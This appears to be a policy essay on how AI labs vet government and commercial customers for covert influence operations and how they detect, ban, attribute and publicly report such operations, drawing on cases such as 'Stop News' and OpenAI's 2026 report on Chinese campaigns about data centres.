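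The lab could not tell from a volume cap whether the ministry was also writing the unsigned posts. If 2,000 readers each reply to 40 drafts a month, that makes 80,000 replies, or 24 million tokens at 300 tokens each. At 60 tokens each, 5,000 posts would add only 300,000 tokens, about 1% of that traffic. Detecting them requires someone to read the requests, which rules out installing the model on the ministry's machines. Because the drafts are secret, the best form of access is a government cloud where the lab runs its own safety software and employs cleared reviewers.

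The lab could reasonably refuse the posts and supply the simulated readers for six months. The contract would let the ministry test only messages that carry its name, and simulate only groups, not named individuals. The ministry would send the lab a link to each tested message it publishes.

A careful person could still refuse both, because what the ministry learns from testing signed messages would also help it write unsigned ones. That objection is decisive if the ministry plans to buy the unsigned posts from another supplier. If the ministry drops the posts or agrees to sign them, the lab can supply the testing and also help with the drafting.

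### The marketing agency

A marketing agency in the EU wants to rewrite 14 news stories a day in 20 languages. That makes 280 articles, or four for each of its 70 sites. At half an hour per article, people would need 140 hours a day to write them all, and the agency's three writers can manage only 48 articles a day.

The plan resembles LKM Company's operation, but a publisher of travel sites could have the same plan. Since most flags on such firms may be false alarms, the resemblance is a reason to ask questions before refusing. The lab asks who owns the sites, whether the sites disclose it, who the reporters are and whether any client is a government or a political party. The agency replies that it owns all 70 sites, that none of them discloses this, that the reporters' names are "house names" and that its clients are confidential.

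The lab can check the agency against sanctions lists but not its clients, so the lab could unknowingly break US sanctions. The agency may also need permission from the publishers whose articles it rewrites. The use violates a ban on deception, because invented reporters and newsrooms that appear independent mislead readers whether or not the articles are political.

The lab should refuse the request as it stands and tell the agency what would change the answer. The agency would have to name the owner on every page, drop the invented reporters, and say which kinds of clients pay for political articles. The lab could then offer ordinary API access, with no resale and a starting cap of 28 articles a day, enough for two languages.

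The lab could check with little work whether the articles carry the owner's name. At full volume the agency would publish 8,400 articles a month, and the lab could find them by searching for their exact sentences. If 2% of them lacked the name, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of those about 87% of the time.

Someone could fairly object that newspapers have long used house names, that a refusal would prevent very little, and that the lab can at least see what a customer on hosted access is doing. The first objection is the strongest, but when a known newspaper uses a pen name, readers still know who the publisher is. Seeing what the customer does is little help if the lab has already seen the problem and accepted it. If the sites were real local papers with named editors and a public owner, this would be a translation job and the lab could take it. If a government were paying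 for the fake newsrooms, the lab should not offer the trial at all.

### The culture ministry

A culture ministry wants AI-generated newsreaders to present a daily ten-minute bulletin in six minority languages. The 60,000 expected viewers have no television news in those languages now. The ministry will label the presenters as AI-generated.

The ministry is the customer, but the state news agency writes the scripts, so the lab has to check both against sanctions lists. The EU's labelling rule for deepfakes might not apply even in a member state, because the AI Act defines deepfakes as content resembling existing people, places or events, and these presenters are invented. The contract should therefore set its own labelling rule.

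The request complies with a deception ban if the label also names the ministry. The label should stay on screen throughout the bulletin, because viewers will cut clips and repost them. A watermark can help identify clips after somebody crops out the label.

The lab can host the tuned voices and faces on its own servers so that the ministry can't reuse a familiar newsreader in an unlabelled video. The ministry may reasonably want to own the voices for the sake of the languages, so the lab could give it the recordings and pronunciation data, which speakers can use for other projects, and keep only the finished presenters.

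The lab may have no one who speaks these languages, so a fluent editor has to check every bulletin. The six bulletins come to an hour of video a day, and checking them at half speed takes two hours. A cap of 90 minutes of video a day leaves room for corrections. Independent speakers of the languages should review a sample every three months. The lab would stop the service immediately if a presenter appeared without the labels or on an undeclared account, but would allow time to fix translation errors.

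The lab should supply the ministry on these terms. The main objection is that an honest label does little to help viewers who have no other news in their language, and the state would gain a new and trusted way to give them its own version of events. A lab that took this seriously might refuse any ministry in a country without a free press. But such a ministry already broadcasts in the majority language, and a refusal would also deny minorities flood warnings and vaccination notices.

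The answer would change if the ministry had recently closed independent broadcasters in those languages or jailed their journalists, because the newsreaders would then be replacing them. Before it signs, the lab can ask journalists who work in those languages whether this has happened.

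## Monitoring accounts, cutting them off and reporting

A lab knows where to look for the culture ministry's bulletins because the contract names the channel. Operators who open ordinary accounts have no such contract, so the lab has to pick them out of its traffic, decide how sure it is about them and choose whom to tell.

### From a lead to a ban

The Bangui and Kenyan cases began with outside tips. Anthropic found the other seven influence operations itself. It credits its detection systems for two of them, the Malaysian platform and the Russian newsdesks, and its own investigations for the remaining five.

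Detection systems look for combinations of activities. Many people translate political articles or build websites, but few plan a campaign, choose its targets and write its posts in the voices of a dozen different people. OpenAI says it studies patterns of behaviour instead of single exchanges, because many of the requests it sees fall into a "gray zone" where the same prompt could have an innocent purpose. Before the lab acts, a person should read the account's history.

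"Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2024, illustrates the later steps. OpenAI traced it using identifying details that Meta had published about a network on its own platforms. In the matching ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI found political articles and short comments in English and French, and advertising copy for businesses around St Petersburg. This combination suggested that a marketing company was running the operation.

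Investigators then search for the accounts' output online. OpenAI found the articles on websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain, and the comments on X. A match shows that the customer's text reached the site, but not that the customer runs it. Shared infrastructure is stronger evidence of who runs a site. Anthropic tied LKM's 70 or so sites to one account through their shared hosting set-up, and published the identifier so that other companies could act on it.

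Attribution means working out where the operators are, who employs them and who is paying. For "Stop News", OpenAI named the country and the likely type of employer but no client. Investigators also state how confident they are. Anthropic had high confidence that Emirati officials were behind the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. It had only low confidence that a user who sought informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an officer. Confidence levels describe the strength of the evidence, so they help readers only if investigators also describe that evidence.

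The lab then closes the accounts. It might learn more by waiting, but the operators would keep using its model in the meantime. A short delay is easier to defend when hardly anyone reads the posts than when a user is trying to get people arrested. Anthropic also builds new detection rules from a banned operation's habits, partly because it expects some operators, such as the one in Bangladesh, to come back.

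OpenAI sent the "Stop News" indicators, which are traces such as web addresses and account names, to platforms and to unnamed "relevant authorities". It also published four of the web addresses. Platforms also send information to labs. According to ADF Magazine, Meta found a Russian network aimed at sub-Saharan Africa and told OpenAI, which investigated separately and removed the network. Meta took down 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages, Vanguard reported. Code for Africa, a data journalism nonprofit, checked the campaign independently, which is rare for cases in threat reports.

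### What "Stop News" did after the ban

A year later, OpenAI reported that the operators had returned to ChatGPT and that it had banned them again. Together, the two reports show unusually clearly what an operation looked like before and after a ban.

| | October 2024 report | October 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Main output | Articles, comments and many cartoon-style images | Articles and video scripts, few images |
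| Audience on X | Mostly fewer than 100 followers per account | 172 followers for the main African account |
| Audience elsewhere | 2,100 followers on Facebook and Instagram, by Meta's count | About 1,900 followers each on YouTube and TikTok |
| Breakout category | 3 | 2 |

The ban did not stop the operation, because a lab can close accounts on its own service but can't remove websites or newsreaders made elsewhere. By January 2025, three months after the first report, a TikTok channel linked to the operation featured an AI-generated newsreader praising Russia, apparently made with another company's tool. One of the four web addresses that OpenAI had published still belonged to the operation's African site in 2025.

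The clearest change was in the operation's use of AI images, which the French agency Viginum found had "fallen drastically" after Meta and OpenAI published their reports. The operators moved to short videos, so they may have lost little besides that format.

The videos had a modest audience. The YouTube channel's 50 videos drew about 255,000 views, an average of 5,100 each. The videos OpenAI found ranged from 87 to 63,300 views. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them, and no post from the main X account had more than four retweets.

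The rating fell, even though the operation's following on video platforms had grown, because the 2024 rating was based on a mistake. OpenAI had put the operation in Category Three largely because a school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and a Californian association of chambers of commerce appeared to have agreed "information partnerships" with the fake outlets. Viginum and independent researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the organisations' websites to post the partnership announcements without the administrators' knowledge.

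OpenAI publicly corrected the rating and credited the people who found the error. The correction is in the 2025 report, but the 2024 page still gives Category Three, so someone who finds only the older page could think that a Welsh school worked with a Russian front.

### A report about OpenAI's own industry

On 10 June 2026, OpenAI published a report on two groups of ChatGPT accounts it had banned, both probably operated from China. One group produced comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. X accounts, probably fake, posted them beside links to genuine news stories. The other group made cartoons attacking US tariffs, with instructions to show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping.

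OpenAI judged that the first group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. It could not establish who employed the second group. It also linked the second group to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, based on which accounts amplified each other and when. This link is the weakest part of the report, because ChatGPT apparently wrote none of those accounts' posts.

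Most of the posts got little or no visible response, and OpenAI rated the activity Category One. It gave that rating in the part on tariffs and gave no separate rating in the part on data centres. CyberScoop's *‘Likely’ Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT to stir debate* reported ratings of 1 and 2 for the two campaigns. Whichever ratings are correct, OpenAI found no breakout to a real audience.

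OpenAI needs data centres. CyberScoop pointed out that the company has sought funding to build them and is "not a neutral party". OpenAI's report does not mention this interest.

OpenAI said it published the findings to help companies, governments and the public recognise covert attempts to manipulate a legitimate debate. It considered the case important because Chinese operators were testing messages opposing AI infrastructure. It compared the attacks on its reputation to a 2022 campaign in which fake accounts attacked Lynas, a rare earths company that planned a plant in Texas. Ben Nimmo, who now leads investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that the company saw no sign the operators had succeeded.

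Critics thought the report suited OpenAI too well. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called it a convenient narrative for developers who face local opposition. TechSpot objected to OpenAI saying the accounts had "claimed" electricity prices were rising, since Bloomberg had found increases of up to 267% near data centres. The operators misrepresented who they were, but their complaint about prices had some truth in it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, saw the findings as a serious warning. Its *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) cites them as evidence that some nations will use deception to stop their rivals from building AI.

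The report appeared during a political fight over who was behind the opposition to data centres. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had attributed some of it to "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, who is developing a data centre in Utah, had accused a local nonprofit of working for the Chinese government. The nonprofit's communications director said O'Leary claimed that millions of dollars were involved. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) recounts that NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024. On the day OpenAI published the report, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on the debate.

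Independent researchers saw little sign of a large Chinese campaign. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reported that the analytics company Graphika, after tracking the subject for a year, found that Americans were leading the online opposition. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR, "We haven't found much." In August, X examined 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts and identified 200, or 0.1%, that were posting about American AI and energy policy in a way that could manipulate the debate. X isn't neutral either, since its owner, Elon Musk, depends on data centres for his AI businesses, as Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) noted.

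OpenAI's main findings are probably right, and it was candid about the posts' tiny reach. Publishing a small case was also normal for the company, since none of the five operations in its May 2024 report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, scored above Category Two. The conflict of interest is more likely to have affected the report's emphasis than its findings, because OpenAI devoted a whole report to these two groups and described data centres as a foundation of American leadership. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have treated fake accounts that praised data centres the same way.

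OpenAI could have reduced the problem by stating its interest on the first page and asking independent researchers to check the posts before publication. It could also have said that its evidence concerned fake accounts and had no bearing on who funds local activists. That would not have undone O'Leary's accusation, but it would have made the report harder to use in later accusations.

### The government offices that dealt with such reports

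OpenAI did not say which authorities it told about "Stop News" in 2024, but four American offices were the obvious candidates at the time. *The Rise and Fall of America's Response to Foreign Election Meddling* (DiResta and Jurecic, 2025) describes the offices' work and the first closures. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) covers the cuts into this year.

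| Office | What it did | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | Investigated foreign operations and gave platforms information they could choose to use | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helped state and local officials protect elections | Staff working on foreign disinformation went on leave in February 2025; the agency has lost about a third of its workforce |
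| Foreign Malign Influence Center, in the office of the director of national intelligence | Tracked foreign campaigns and coordinated intelligence on them | Director Tulsi Gabbard scaled it back in August 2025 and other offices took over many of its duties |
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Identified and exposed foreign propaganda | Its funding lapsed in December 2024 and its successor closed in April 2025 |

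Congress did not allow the Foreign Malign Influence Center to close formally before 2028, according to Just Security, so it may still exist on paper. The Alliance for Securing Democracy called it the last federal body dedicated to tracking state-sponsored interference.

Michigan Public (2025) reported that Bondi's order said disbanding the task force would free resources for more pressing priorities and end the "weaponization" of prosecutors' powers. Secretary of State Marco Rubio presented the State Department closure as a return to free speech principles, according to ASIS International. Republicans had accused these offices of helping to censor conservatives.

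DiResta and Jurecic reject that accusation. DiResta has a personal stake because she worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that stopped working on elections under political pressure. But both concede that officials sometimes misidentified foreign operations, and that there are legitimate questions about how far a government should be involved. Contact between officials and platforms had already shrunk before the 2024 election, after lawsuits over alleged censorship.

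Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, American intelligence agencies were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, but the cuts had made it harder to pass warnings to election officials, according to CNN reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) reports that cooperation with industry had also weakened. CISA renewed some of its support in September, and Arizona planned to accept it, but some officials said it had come too late, according to DiMolfetta's *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (2026). In October, two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees reported better access to information under Jay Clayton, the current intelligence chief, according to DiMolfetta's *Russia targets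 Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (2026). A lab can therefore still find someone in Washington who wants its findings, but that person is less likely to be able to warn a county election office.

European governments do part of this work. Viginum's research led to the correction of the "Stop News" rating. In June 2025, Viginum, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) and the British Foreign Office jointly exposed African Initiative, a Russian news agency that operates in Africa (EEAS, *African initiative*, 2025). EEAS also publishes a yearly report on foreign manipulation, and the latest one opens with Moldova's 2025 election.

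These offices can't replace the American ones, because European officials have no reason to keep in touch with election clerks in Arizona. Companies that tip each other off and researchers at places like Clemson, Graphika and Code for Africa do the rest of the work. Labs should therefore make their own contacts among state election officials well before an election, so that they can report false stories aimed at American voters.

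### What a useful report contains

The Brennan Center wants AI and social media companies to publish regular reports on the scale of each campaign and the steps they took against it, but a good report would include more.

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds, not counting any it stopped without publishing. If a lab closed 100 influence investigations in a year and published only the ten with the widest reach, three of them in Category Four, readers would see a rate of 30% when the true rate was 3%. Trends are also hard to interpret without a full count. OpenAI's highest rating rose from Category Two in its first influence report to Category Five in October 2026, which could mean that operations improved, that OpenAI got better at tracing them or that it chose different cases. A table of all closed cases by category, source of the lead and suspected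 sponsor would help to separate these explanations while telling operators very little about how the lab caught them.

**Evidence that outsiders can check.** The "Stop News" partnerships were on public websites, so Viginum could show that they were probably false. Reports should therefore list the sites and accounts involved and link to archived copies of the posts. Facebook and Twitter used to go further by giving data sets to research groups, which reached their own conclusions. Prompts are harder to publish because they can contain private information and reveal how the lab detects misuse. A lab could instead let two or three outside researchers read them in confidence and say publicly whether they agree with the attribution.

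**Errors, appeals and replies.** A lab should publish corrections on the original page as well as in the next report. It should also say how many people appealed against a ban for influence activity and how many got their accounts back. It should ask any firm it names for a response and print it. Anthropic's reports on LKM and BBS include no such response. OpenAI set a good example in 2024 when it said it had no indication that a renovation company mentioned in the "Stop News" material was involved. Labs should also tell anyone an operation impersonated. The Emirati user used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation, which could warn the United Nations about false testimony only if somebody told it.

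Anthropic named Emirati officials although Washington treats the Emirates as a partner. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory had already published a joint analysis of a covert Pentagon operation. A lab may have commercial reasons to avoid cases that involve friendly states, and it may also be unable to see them, as Anthropic was unable to see the US military's prompts. Each report should state which kinds of customer the investigators can't monitor and whether any government is exempt from the ban on fake accounts.

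If a lab suspects its own government, sending the evidence only to that government's agencies would be pointless. The lab should give it to independent researchers and publish on the same schedule as it would for Russia or China. A contract with a secrecy clause may forbid this, but the lab can at least disclose that it has signed such a contract.
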